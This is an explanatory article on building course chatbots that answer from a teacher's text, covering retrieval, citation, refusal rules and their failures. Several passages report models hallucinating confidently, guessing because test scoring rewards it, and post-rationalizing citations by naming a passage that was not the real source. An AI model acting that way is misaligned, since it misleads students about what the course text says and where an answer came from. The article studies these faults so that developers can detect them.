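# Grounding a teaching chatbot in a supplied text: citations, refusals and how the rules fail

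## What a text-grounded teaching chatbot is and how it answers

A text-grounded teaching chatbot is a program that answers students' questions from a text their teacher has chosen, such as a textbook, lecture notes or slides. It runs on a general-purpose language model, like the ones behind ChatGPT and Gemini. The developer adds a way to give the model pieces of the course text with each question, and a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions the model receives before the student writes anything. The developer uses this prompt to instruct the model to answer only from the supplied text, to cite or quote the passage that contains the answer, and to refuse when the text doesn't contain one.

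Several courses have used such chatbots. Groher, Heissenberger and Vierhauser (2026) describe a Python tutor for first-year business students in *Design and Deployment of a Course-Aware AI Tutor in an Introductory Programming Course*. *Design and Evaluation of a RAG-Based Educational Assistant Grounded in Course Materials* (2026) reports on a vocational class in Madrid, where 19 students and their instructor spent an hour using an assistant built on the class's materials. Shapiro and Lindemann (2026) present CourseChat, a tutor for six course offerings at a business school, in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education*.

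An invented example makes the workings easier to follow. Suppose the supplied text is a finance textbook, and page 212 contains these two sentences:

> A firm that holds more cash can meet its debts more easily when credit is scarce. Cash earns a low return.

Three questions about this passage call for different replies. The passage contains the answer to "What does holding cash help with?" It doesn't contain an answer to "How much cash should a firm hold?", since it gives a benefit and a drawback of cash but no amount. "Why does cash guarantee survival?" rests on a false premise, because being able to pay debts more easily doesn't guarantee survival.

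### How a language model writes a reply

A language model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time. At each step it computes how likely every possible next word is, given all the words so far, then picks one, adds it and repeats. Those likelihoods depend on the model's training and its context. During training, developers adjusted billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fitted a very large body of text, and the facts those numbers encode are the model's own knowledge. The context is everything the model receives for this one reply, including instructions, passages from the textbook and earlier messages. The model uses both in the same computation, and nothing in the finished sentence shows which of them a given word came from.

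The method produces fluent prose whether or not the content is true. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. One answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", another gave an investment fund, and the third answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none of the answers expressed doubt. This is usually called hallucination, which here means a confident falsehood.

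Their explanation starts with what text can teach. Grammar and spelling follow patterns, so a model learns them from examples. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that never met the date can only produce something date-shaped. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a lower bound. Take a model fresh from next-word training and use its own probabilities to sort statements into valid ones and errors, on a test set with half of each. If it sorts a share *m* wrongly, the share of errors in the text it generates obeys

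error rate ≥ 2*m* − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| and |E| count the valid and the erroneous statements among all plausible ones, and δ measures a mismatch between the model's probabilities and those of its training text. For any birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so |V|/|E| is tiny, and δ tends to be small at this stage of training. A model that cannot tell right dates from wrong ones must therefore write wrong ones often, even if its training text contained no mistakes at all. In a simplified setting the bound becomes easy to picture: if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear over and over, and models rarely miss them.

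This mathematical result is about models in general and involves no students or course material, but it is relevant to teaching. A lecturer's own definition, or a case that appears in only one textbook, is the sort of rare fact that a model recalls poorly from its training, which is a good reason to put the relevant page into the model's context.

Later stages of training remove many such errors but not all, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models for those that remain. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-five chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a test deducts a point for each wrong answer, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, so "I don't know" scores higher. On one set of factual questions, an OpenAI model that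 answered nearly everything and got more than three quarters wrong had slightly higher accuracy than another that made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives some evidence of what happens inside a model when it declines to answer. It reports that refusal is the default in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of internal signals leads the model to state that it lacks the information, and a competing "known entity" signal switches that group off. The name of the basketball player Michael Jordan triggers the competing signal, but the unknown name Michael Batkin does not, so the model declines. When the researchers forced the signal on for Batkin, the model answered that he plays chess. The same error can occur without intervention when a model recognises a name but has no facts to go with it.

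The experiment tested refusals to questions about names, and those refusals depended on what the model had learned in training. A teacher wants refusals to depend on whether the textbook covers the question. Any large model's training data covers the subject of "How much cash should a firm hold?", even if the textbook doesn't, so a mechanism that responds to familiarity would not help and might do harm.

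Hallucinations "have become less common", according to the announcement of an international expert review, carried by AAP as *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*. But a supplied text doesn't prevent every kind of error. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the scoring paper, distinguishes falsehoods about the outside world from statements that contradict the prompt. One leading model of the time, asked how many times the letter D occurs in DEEPSEEK, answered "2" or "3" in each of ten trials, even though the word was in its context. Supplying page 212 helps a model that would otherwise rely on memory, but the model can still misread the page.

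### One question on its way through the system

Work begins before any student arrives. The developer's program cuts the textbook into passages and stores each one with its page number. The Madrid assistant aimed at pieces of about 1,200 characters, each overlapping the next by about 150, so that a sentence near a cut keeps some of its surroundings. (A short set of notes can go into the context whole, with no search at all.) After that, the answerable question travels like this:

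1. A student types "What does holding cash help with?"
2. The program searches the stored passages for those that bear on the question. The Madrid assistant turns the question and every passage into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and keeps the five passages whose numbers lie closest to the question's. Suppose page 212 comes out on top.
3. The program assembles the context: the system prompt, the five passages with a number on each, and the question. For this reply the model receives nothing else of the book.
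4. The model writes, "Holding cash helps a firm meet its debts when credit is scarce", and adds a marker for passage 1.
5. The program finds the marker, looks up which passage had that number, and puts the book's title and "p. 212" in its place.
6. The student sees the answer with its source. In CourseChat, a click on the citation opens a card with the excerpt and, where the program has them, the chapter, section and page.

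Searching first and writing second is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The term goes back to Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), who joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*.

When the chatbot cites a source, the model chooses only the marker, and ordinary code supplies the title and page number. The chatbot is therefore unlikely to invent a book or page number, as chatbots without retrieval often used to do. It can still attach the wrong marker, which gives the reader a real page unrelated to the claim. Students may also misread the relevance score that CourseChat displays beside its sources. Shapiro and Lindemann explain that the score measures how well a passage matches the question, not whether the answer is right.

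A bad reply can result from an error at almost any step. The search may miss the relevant page, a filter may discard it, or the model may receive the page and misstate its content. A follow-up such as "and why is that?" may reach the search without the topic it refers to. These faults need different fixes, and a better model fixes only some of them.

Chatbots are designed to handle failed searches in different ways. The Madrid assistant always gives the model the five best matches, however poor, and relies on it to detect that they don't contain the answer. CourseChat sets a minimum relevance score and reports when no passage in the course reaches it. This minimum filters out irrelevant passages but does little against one that is on the right topic and lacks the answer, such as page 212 for a student who asks how much cash to hold.

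### The three rules

In a system prompt the rules can be as short as this:

1. Answer only from the passages provided.
2. After each statement, cite the passage that supports it, or quote its words.
3. If the passages do not contain the answer, reply that the course text does not cover the question.

The wording of these rules varies. Groher and colleagues formally required their Python tutor to follow the first and third rules. It should draw exclusively on course materials, use only the concepts, methods and terminology that the course covers, and reject anything outside with a notice. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) used general question sets and no course material. Their single prompt required all three rules: use only the numbered passages, end every sentence with exactly one citation, and answer "I don't know" when the passages fall short.

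Teachers hope the first and third rules will reduce errors. The first has the model answer from an edited text instead of its memory, and the third removes the need to guess. All 19 students in Madrid agreed that the assistant's answers seemed correct most of the time, but nobody marked the answers, so this is evidence of the students' trust rather than of accuracy. The first rule also goes against the way a model works, because giving it passages does not stop it from using its own knowledge. On one standard question set, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8 per cent of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. They counted this as an advantage, but those answers would break a teacher's rule to keep to the book.

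The first rule should also make the chatbot's answers agree with the course, which is a well-documented wish among teachers. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026) interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, about general-purpose chatbots. One teacher generated a twelve-question exam and found that three or four questions matched the textbook. A vice-principal banned teachers from using ChatGPT after an answer contradicted the prescribed book. Pupils can be just as strict. In *From Answer Generators to Reasoning Facilitators* (2026), a junior-high pupil stopped reading a solution once it used something from the high-school syllabus, though she didn't complain that it was wrong. One of the Madrid students said, "I like that it works only with the notes we provide." Teachers who tried the tutor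 in *An Experience Report on a Pedagogically Controlled, Curriculum-Constrained AI Tutor* (2025), a trial with 13 participants, also valued its clear and consistent output.

People want answers they can check, and citations make that possible, though readers may not use them to do so. The secondary teachers in *AI as a Teaching Partner* (2025) treated verification as central to trust, and science teachers among them told the AI to cite its sources or to keep to a set of trusted ones. Eleven of the 19 Madrid students agreed that the assistant encouraged them to go back to the original materials, but they responded much more favorably to its explanations.

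The assistant should refuse to answer "How much cash should a firm hold?", one of the two harder questions about cash, and ideally mention what page 212 does offer. If it fails, it will probably give a sensible-sounding rule of thumb that the model learned elsewhere, such as enough cash for three months of expenses. The advice may be sound, but it did not come from the course. One Madrid student noticed that the assistant declined questions that were plainly off the subject but sometimes answered closely related ones that the syllabus did not cover. The third rule also has a drawback. Ten of the 19 agreed that the assistant was sometimes unable to answer because it was confined to the syllabus.

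The question "Why does cash guarantee survival?" needs something between an answer and a refusal. A good reply corrects the premise and then gives what the page supports, which is that cash makes debts easier to meet when credit is scarce, not that it guarantees survival. Shapiro and Lindemann found this kind of mistake when they tested a candidate model on twelve stored cases from their business courses, each with its source passages. The model had to list exact quotations as evidence before answering, and a program then checked every quotation against the source. One answer passed because its quotation was accurate, even though its explanation wrongly turned a qualified benefit of holding cash into a guarantee.

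### Four tests of an answer

That case shows why it isn't enough to ask whether a grounded chatbot's answer is right. Groundedness, which many papers call faithfulness, is the extent to which the supplied text supports the claims in an answer. Correctness is whether the answer is true, whatever the text contains. Citation support is whether the cited passage backs the statement it is attached to. Citation faithfulness is whether the model drew the statement from that passage. An answer can fail any of these tests while passing another, as these replies about cash show.

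| Reply, and how it came about | Does the textbook support it? (groundedness) | Is it true? (correctness) | Does the cited page back it? (citation support) | Did it come from the cited page? (citation faithfulness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cash earns a low return (p. 212)", taken from the page in a year when deposits pay more than most bonds | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Cash lets a firm buy a rival quickly (p. 212)", from the model's own knowledge | No | Yes | No | No |
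| "Cash earns a low return (p. 340)", from the model's own knowledge, where p. 340 is about cash dividends | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| "Cash earns a low return (p. 212)", from the model's own knowledge, with the page attached afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Cash guarantees survival (p. 212)", an overstatement of the page | No | No | No | Yes |

A student with the book open can check in a minute whether a cited passage supports the chatbot's answer. Checking whether the answer is correct takes knowledge from outside the book, because a chatbot that keeps perfectly to its text will repeat the text's mistakes. A citation can also lead to a real passage that doesn't support the answer. When Shapiro and Lindemann reviewed ten selected requests to CourseChat, every citation led to a real passage, yet two of the answers contradicted their source. Ten requests chosen for diagnosis are weak evidence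 of how often this happens.

Citation faithfulness differs from the others because nobody can see it on the screen. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) counts a citation as faithful only if the passage both supports the statement and causally influenced it. In the paper's example, a model is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" It may take "Berlin" from a passage and cite it, or it may produce "Berlin" from its own knowledge and then look for a passage that agrees, which the paper calls post-rationalization. The reader gets the same sentence and the same citation either way.

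A researcher has to alter the context to catch a model citing a passage that was not the source of its answer. Khan and Bhuyan gave a small open model five Wikipedia passages and asked it who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the article about him. The researchers then added four words of that answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the plot summary of a Batman television episode and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the episode, although the article on Ledger was still in the context. The episode can hardly have been its source, because the model had given the same answer before those words were added.

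A model may answer from its own knowledge and pick a page to cite afterwards. If a student opens page 212 and finds the claim there, this probably doesn't matter for that answer, because the student has the support they need. It can matter for the next question. The model will look reliable as long as the textbook agrees with most other books, but it is most likely to go wrong where the course has its own definition or method, which is where the teacher most wanted the chatbot to follow the book.

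## Preparing the text and retrieving the right passage

A chatbot can follow the course's own definition only if the page with that definition reaches the model. The developer can put the whole text in the context with every question, or have the program search the text and send the model a few passages. The better choice depends on how long the text is, which model is used, and how many questions students ask.

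### The whole text or a few passages

A text's length alone now rarely decides whether to give a chatbot the whole text or only retrieved passages. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and 500 characters of English make about 125 tokens. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) note in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* that early versions of GPT-4 accepted between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's reference page for developers, gives that model's limit as 1,050,000. In *Comparing RAG and GraphRAG for Page-Level Retrieval Question Answering*, Chen, Li and colleagues used a 628-page mathematics textbook in which five pages take up about 3,700 tokens. At that rate the whole book has roughly 465,000 tokens, less than half of GPT-6 Astra's limit.

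It would also be expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and doubles the rate for requests above 272,000 tokens, so a single question with the whole book in the context costs about $9.30 for the input alone. With five retrieved pages, the same question costs about 4 cents. Caching reduces the difference because the provider stores its processing of text that stays the same between questions and charges less to reuse it. With caching, a question with the whole book costs about 93 cents. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices of $8 per million tokens and 20 cents per million cached tokens, so a book of this length costs about $3.70 to read without the cache and 9 cents with it. A class that asks hundreds of questions in the week before an exam would save a lot. Providers don't store the text indefinitely, so a chatbot that gets a few questions a day would save much less.

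Hamilton and colleagues measured how much the extra reading improves accuracy. They asked two small models 162 questions about three workshop machines, supplying either all three manuals (about 248,000 tokens) or passages found by a search (about 8,400). A judge model (a language model that scores another model's answers) marked 73.1 per cent of answers correct with the full manuals and 65.4 per cent with the better of two search methods. Using the full manuals cost 26 times as much per question, with no discount for caching, and the replies took about as long. In 52 cases only the full manuals led to a correct answer, but in 27 cases only the search did. The test involved no students, and the judge sometimes marked a model wrong for correctly reporting that the manuals didn't contain the answer, a flaw that matters for a grounded chatbot.

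*Potential for Enhanced Learning in Machine Learning Classes* (Wright, 2027) reports a similar result with the slides, lecture transcripts and readings of a real machine-learning course at the University of Virginia. A language model rewrote part of this material as 12 linked pages with citations to the originals. Claude Opus 5 then answered 59 questions twice, once with a fixed set of these pages in its context and once with five passages retrieved from them. A judge model found 98 per cent of the answers grounded with the full pages and 81 per cent with retrieval. On the 14 questions that required material from several pages, the figures were 100 and 64 per cent.

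Wright used a tiny collection and ran each question only once, so the result is weak evidence about a 600-page textbook. The types of error are more informative. Eleven of the answers based on retrieval were ungrounded, and the search had missed the right page for only two of them. In the other nine, the model received relevant passages but added details that they didn't support. Wright suspects that the model tends to fill in what's missing when it gets an excerpt without the surrounding text. If so, a better search would not have prevented most of these errors.

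Older advice against long contexts rested on tests in which models overlooked evidence in the middle of the text. The strongest models no longer have this problem. In a common test, the model must reproduce the reply to one of eight similar requests hidden in a long conversation. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the new model scored 100 per cent on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3 per cent on texts of up to a million. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5 and 73.8 per cent. A school that runs a cheaper or open model can't assume it will do as well. *General Decision Models* (2026) reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 still made least use of evidence near the middle.

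Finding a sentence in a long text is also easier than working with what it says. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) reports that leading models of early 2026 did well on its simpler tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks grew harder. *ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on texts of 8,000 to a million tokens. When the maximum length was raised from 128,000 tokens to a million, the overall score fell by 24.3 per cent on average, though Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 8.5 per cent. Some of the average loss comes from models that can't accept a million tokens. Question answering was among the abilities that declined most.

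Long contexts may also make a chatbot worse at refusing questions that its text doesn't answer. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, generated documents from a database of invented facts, then asked 35 open-weight models (ones anyone can download and run) about things the documents didn't mention. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model made up an answer 1.19 per cent of the time. With 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could read that much made up answers more than 10 per cent of the time. Roig works for an AI vendor, used no course material, and tested models from 2025 or earlier, so current models may well do better. A developer who plans to load a whole textbook should still test the chatbot with unanswerable questions at that length.

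It therefore makes sense to put the whole text in the context if it is a set of lecture notes or a single chapter. For a long textbook, retrieval is cheaper and still safer with a weak model. The type of question also matters. According to *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails* (2025), long contexts work better when the evidence is spread evenly across documents, and retrieval works better when the evidence sits in a few places and the search finds them. Hamilton and colleagues suggest retrieving by default and loading the full text when the search results look doubtful or the question spans several sections. Alternatively, a chatbot could search for the right chapter and then load all of it.

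### Turning course files into passages

Both methods need clean text, which course files seldom contain. A PDF records the position of each character on the page, and a program has to reconstruct lines, columns and paragraphs from those positions. *Retrieval-Augmented Tutoring for Algorithm Tracing and Problem-Solving in AI Education* (Jain, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done for KITE, a tutor for algorithms and problem-solving in a university course on AI. The program extracts one page at a time, so that every piece of text stays linked to its page. It then compares the top two and bottom two lines of all the pages and deletes whatever recurs, such as a running title. A title like "Corporate Finance, Chapter 7", if left in every passage of a chapter, would make the passages look more alike to a search than they are. The program also removes page numbers and special characters.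 Removing special characters from a mathematics text needs care, because some of them may belong to formulas.

A scanned page is an image with no text until character-recognition software reads the letters. Formulas are hard to extract from both scans and ordinary PDFs because their meaning depends on position. A raised *n* is an exponent, but simple extraction may turn it into an ordinary letter on the line. Chen and colleagues used an OpenAI vision model to transcribe each page of their textbook into LaTeX, a typed notation that marks exponents and fractions explicitly. Vision models can also misread pages, so it's worth comparing a sample of the transcribed formulas with the printed ones.

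Tables lose their layout in a similar way. The program may separate a column of numbers from its headings, leaving a passage such as "1.2 3.4 5.1" that a student can't interpret and a search won't find. If the program repeats the headings beside each number ("return on cash, 2024: 1.2 per cent"), every row makes sense by itself.

Text-only extraction leaves out diagrams. Hamilton and colleagues note that machine manuals put essential information in connector layouts, warning symbols and labelled drawings, and the same is true of many biology or engineering textbooks. One remedy is to retrieve pictures as well as text. Wright reports that, in an earlier study of the same course, retrieving five text passages and five images supplied everything needed for specific questions but made answers to general questions less faithful and less accurate. For a few important diagrams, a teacher can write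 a short description and store it under the page number.

Most courses also have material in several formats. Shen, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students*, used separate converters for the slides, PDFs, programming notebooks and web pages of a data-science course with 400 students. They put the source's name in each passage so that the model could cite it. They also found that more material can make the search worse. When they included old exams and quizzes, an average of 7.5 of the top ten results for a conceptual question were similar exam questions, which crowded out the lecture notes explaining the concept. They then removed both from the general search.

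Next the program cuts the text into passages. Their sizes vary widely. KITE has a target of 500 characters, Chen and colleagues kept whole pages, and Wright used 1,500 tokens, or about 6,000 characters. A short passage has one topic, which makes it easier to match with a question, but it may lack the sentence that qualifies it. If a cut falls between the two sentences on page 212 of the invented finance textbook, a student who asks whether holding cash is a good idea may hear only about the benefit. A long passage keeps both sentences together, but it may cover three topics and be a poor match for a question about any one of them.

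KITE reduces the context lost between passages by repeating the last two sentences of each passage at the start of the next and keeping section headings with the text. In mathematics, a theorem is often at the bottom of one page and its proof at the top of the next, so Chen and colleagues recommend retrieving the neighbouring pages too. None of these projects varied the size of its passages, so a developer has to test which size suits a particular book.

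The program should save the page number as a label on each passage before it deletes the number from the text. A page's number in the PDF file often differs from its printed number, because the file counts the cover and the table of contents. If printed page 212 is page 230 of the file, every citation will be wrong by 18 pages unless the program corrects the difference. When the developer puts the whole text in the context, the program must insert page markers, or the model will have no page to cite.

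Courses change during the term, and an old version of a lecture can stay in the store beside the new one. The search can't identify the current version because both cover the same topic. In Wright's test, one of the two failed searches was for the current slide deck among several on a method. It returned navigation pages, such as an index, instead of the page about the method. It is best to remove the old passages whenever a new file is added, store a date with each passage, and leave out pages that only list other pages. Replacing a lecture affects only its own passages, but changing the embedding model means processing the entire text again.

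### Searching by meaning and by keyword

Developers call the lists of numbers that the Madrid assistant compares embeddings. A separate model produces them, after training that places texts with similar meanings close together. In KITE each list has 3,072 numbers. The usual measure of how closely a question matches a passage is cosine similarity, which compares the directions in which their lists point:

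cos(*q*, *p*) = (*q*₁*p*₁ + *q*₂*p*₂ + … + *q*ₙ*p*ₙ) / (|*q*| |*p*|)

Here *q*₁ to *q*ₙ are the question's numbers, *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the passage's, and |*q*| and |*p*| are the lengths of the two lists when drawn as arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If each list had only two numbers, a question at (0.6, 0.8) and a passage at (0.8, 0.6) would have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, while a passage at (1, 0) would score 0.6. These arrows all have length 1, so dividing by the lengths changes nothing. KITE rescales its lists to length 1 in advance.

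This kind of search compares meanings, so it can find page 212 for "Why do companies keep money in the bank?" even though the question doesn't contain the word "cash". It is less reliable with names, symbols and abbreviations, where the exact characters matter more than the general topic.

Keyword search looks for the words themselves. The standard formula, BM25, adds up a score for each word *w* of the question:

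score = Σ idf(*w*) × *f*(*k* + 1) / (*f* + *k*(1 − *b* + *bL*/*L̄*))

Here *f* is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and idf(*w*) is a weight that is larger for words found in few passages, so "liquidity" counts for more than "firm". *L* is the length of the passage and *L̄* is the average length. The setting *k* makes each further repetition of a word add less to the score, and *b* controls how much a long passage's length lowers its score. BM25 needs no training and runs on any computer, but it misses passages that express the same idea in other words.

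Both methods fail on some questions. About 35 per cent of the forum posts that Shen and colleagues collected concerned a particular project, quiz or exam question, and many gave only its number, such as "P2 Q10". An embedding of so short a reference captures almost no meaning, and a keyword search fails if the file says "Project 2 Question 10". For 36 posts with a question number, an ordinary search found the right question in its top ten results only 27 times. A small language model solved this by rewriting the reference in a standard form, which ordinary code then used to look up the question.

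The student's language can also affect which passages are retrieved. Shen and colleagues searched English course material with the same questions in English, in Mandarin, and in Mandarin translated back into English. Depending on the type of question, the translated questions shared on average 7.0 to 8.9 of their ten results with the English originals, while the Mandarin questions shared 5.7 to 7.5. If students ask questions in a different language from the textbook's, translating the questions before the search seems worthwhile, at least with the older embedding model used in this study.

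### How KITE chooses eight passages

KITE combines both kinds of search and then filters the results in several steps. It first finds the 50 passages whose embeddings are closest to the question's. It then scores each passage, giving similarity of meaning a weight of 70 per cent and keyword matching 30 per cent.

Suppose a student asks, "What does A* do with the CLOSED set?" A* is a method for finding a shortest path, and the CLOSED set is its list of places already examined. One passage explains path-finding in general, and another names both A* and the CLOSED set. With invented scores between 0 and 1, the calculation looks like this:

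| Passage | Meaning | Keywords | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path-finding in general | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.68 |
| A* and its CLOSED set | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.76 |

Ranking by meaning alone would put the general passage first. Including keywords in the score puts the specific passage, which this student needs, ahead of it. Raw BM25 scores have no upper limit, so a developer who copies this method has to rescale them first, or the 30 per cent weight will not have a consistent effect.

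KITE uses keywords only to reorder the 50 candidates found by the search by meaning, so it can't retrieve a passage which that search ranks 51st, however exactly the words match. For a course full of special names or codes, it might be better to run both searches over the entire text and merge the results.

The program then removes near-duplicates. Lecturers often repeat a slide in a revision session, and without this step the same definition could fill several of the eight places. KITE scores each passage as 0.7 × relevance + 0.3 × diversity, where diversity is higher when the passage is less similar to those already chosen.

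A reranker then reads the question together with each remaining passage, one at a time, and scores how well they fit. The embedding model processed the passages before the student asked the question, so its numbers for them can't take the question into account. Reranking is more precise but slower, because the program can't compute the scores in advance, so KITE reranks only the candidates. Finally, KITE gives priority to official course material, adds a bonus of 0.3 for passages with a reranking score above 0.6, and passes the best eight to the model. At about 125 tokens each, they total about 1,000 tokens.

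Jain and colleagues tested the finished system as a whole, with five passages instead of eight, so their results don't show how much each step contributes. A developer could start with the combined search and add the other steps only if they improve results on the course's own questions. The order of the passages in the context can also affect the answers. *Stronger Baselines for Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Long-Context Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which passages kept in their original order led to better answers than the full document did.

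### A test on a mathematics textbook

In a 2026 paper for a conference on educational data mining, Chen and colleagues tested how often a search finds the right page of a textbook. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote one question and answer for each of the book's 628 pages. No students took part, but two of the researchers, who had used the book as undergraduates, discarded the poor questions and kept 477. The only page counted as correct for each question was the one the model had written it from.

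The researchers compared five embedding models with BM25 and with GraphRAG, a method in which a language model first turns the text into a network of concepts and the relations between them. This table gives the share of questions for which each method found the correct page:

| Method | Top result | Top 3 | Top 5 | Top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| voyage-3-large (best embedding model) | 68.6% | 91.0% | 95.8% | 99.4% |
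| OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 54.9% | 81.1% | 89.3% | 93.3% |
| BM25 | 57.9% | 78.0% | 85.5% | 92.9% |
| multilingual-e5 (weakest embedding model) | 45.7% | 70.2% | 79.5% | 87.0% |

GraphRAG returns concepts and summaries instead of a ranked list of pages, so it has only an overall figure, which was 91.4 per cent with a stronger language model and 84.5 per cent with a weaker one. It needed about 47,000 tokens of context per question, compared with 3,700 for five pages. Chen and colleagues suggest that it might do better on questions that link ideas across chapters, which this test didn't include.

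BM25 keyword search beat two of the five embedding models at every list length, but the test favoured it. A model wrote each question from its source page, and 72 per cent of the words in the questions also appeared there. Students who half remember a term will use fewer of the book's words. All the methods would probably score lower on real questions, and keyword search would probably drop the most.

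The researchers also tried asking GPT-4o-mini to rerank the pages. This lowered the accuracy of the top result from 68.6 to 59.3 per cent for the best embedding model, and GPT-4o-mini sometimes listed page numbers that the search hadn't returned. KITE's reranker is a smaller model trained to score pairs of questions and passages. It outputs only a score, so it can't invent a page. Chen and colleagues recommend trying that type instead.

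They then scored the answers using F1, which combines the share of an answer's words that occur in the reference answer with the share of the reference answer's words that occur in the answer. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.475 without retrieval and 0.552 with the best retrieval, a relative gain of 16 per cent. Qwen3.5-35B, an open model that ran on the researchers' own hardware, rose from 0.276 to 0.384, a gain of 39 per cent. The weaker model also gained more in absolute terms (0.108 against 0.077), but even with retrieval it scored below GPT-4o-mini without it. The scores are only a rough guide to quality, because a correct proof in different words or symbols gets a low F1. But for a school that can't afford a commercial model or can't send student data to one, the result is a good reason to put effort into retrieval.

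### How these failures look to a student

The most misleading failure is a refusal that wrongly tells the student the answer isn't in the text. For example, the search may rank the right page ninth when the program passes only the top eight to the model. The model then refuses, which is correct for the passages it received. The student can't tell this from a justified refusal and may conclude that the topic won't be on the exam. Even the best embedding model in the textbook study left the right page out of its top five for about 20 of the 477 questions, and BM25 did so for about 69. Chen and colleagues recommend showing students the three best-matching pages, and a chatbot could do the same whenever it refuses, so that the student has somewhere to look.

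A developer can trace the fault by finding the right page by hand and following it through the system. If the stored text of that page is missing or damaged, the extraction failed. If the text is sound but the page isn't among the candidates, the search failed. If the page was among the candidates but dropped out later, a filter or the reranker removed it. Changing the system prompt or the model makes sense only if the page reached the model. This requires the program to record the passages it retrieved for each question.

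An answer from a neighbouring topic is harder to notice. Suppose a student asks about the return on cash, and the search finds page 340 of the finance textbook, which is about firms that return cash to shareholders as dividends. The chatbot explains dividends accurately from that page and cites it, but the student asked a different question. The same thing can happen when a short follow-up question is sent to the search without its topic. When the best embedding model in the textbook study ranked a wrong page first, that page was within two pages of the right one in 46 per cent of cases, and a student who opened it might well have found the answer nearby. In 35 per cent of cases it came from another chapter, often because the chapters shared terminology.

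If text extraction garbles a formula, the chatbot can cite the right passage and still calculate the wrong answer. The present value of a payment *C* due in *n* years, at an interest rate *r*, is *C*/(1 + *r*)ⁿ, so 100 euros due in two years at 10 per cent are worth about 83 euros today. If the extraction loses the fraction bar and the exponent, the passage reads "C (1 + r) n", which gives 220 euros. A capable model will often recognise a famous formula and restore it from its own knowledge, so nobody notices the damage. It can't do that for a formula that the lecturer devised, so those formulas should be checked by hand.

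When a diagram is missing, the chatbot may tell the student "as the figure shows" without showing a figure, or refuse a question that the book answers in a drawing. It may also describe a typical diagram of the subject, with labels that differ from the book's. Students send pictures too. Shen and colleagues excluded 238 of their 620 forum posts from the test because they contained images, many of them screenshots, so their results leave out more than a third of what students asked. Current models such as GPT-6 Astra accept images as well as text, so a developer can store a picture of each page beside its text and give the model both.

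## Instructing the model to answer only from the text

Once the model receives the right page, the system prompt sets how freely the model may use it. Course chatbot developers have written versions of this rule that vary widely in strictness, and the weakest don't restrict the model at all.

### From "may refer to" to "ONLY"

Kweon, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant*, print the system prompt of a chatbot for 477 graduate students in an introductory AI programming course at KAIST, a South Korean university. The wording is permissive. It tells the model "you may refer to the retrieved contexts" and lets it answer without them if it doesn't need them. A chatbot with this prompt would break no instruction if it answered "How much cash should a firm hold?" with a rule of thumb from outside the course material.

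*BLADE* (Jayaweera, Huang and Dorr, 2026) describes an assistant for an undergraduate course on language processing whose prompt gives the opposite rule: "ONLY use information provided in the context—do not use any external knowledge". The prompt also tells the model to do its best to find an answer whenever a question seems relevant to the course. These two instructions conflict when the notes cover a topic but lack the answer, as page 212 does for the amount of cash. Jayaweera and colleagues tried BLADE with students but didn't measure the accuracy of its answers, so the trial can't show how well the strict wording worked.

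Two wordings of middling strength come from a mathematics tutor that Levonian, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Retrieval-augmented Generation to Improve Math Question-Answering*, tested on real students' questions. The lighter one offers the textbook section as something that "may be helpful", and only if it is relevant. The stronger one reads "Reference content from this textbook section in your response". The wordings differ most when the passage lacks the answer:

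| Wording | If the passage has the answer | If the passage lacks the answer | Examples from outside the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "may refer to" (Kweon and colleagues) | The model may use the passage or ignore it | The model may answer from its own knowledge | Allowed |
| "may be helpful", if relevant (Levonian and colleagues) | The model may borrow from the passage | The model may answer from its own knowledge | Allowed |
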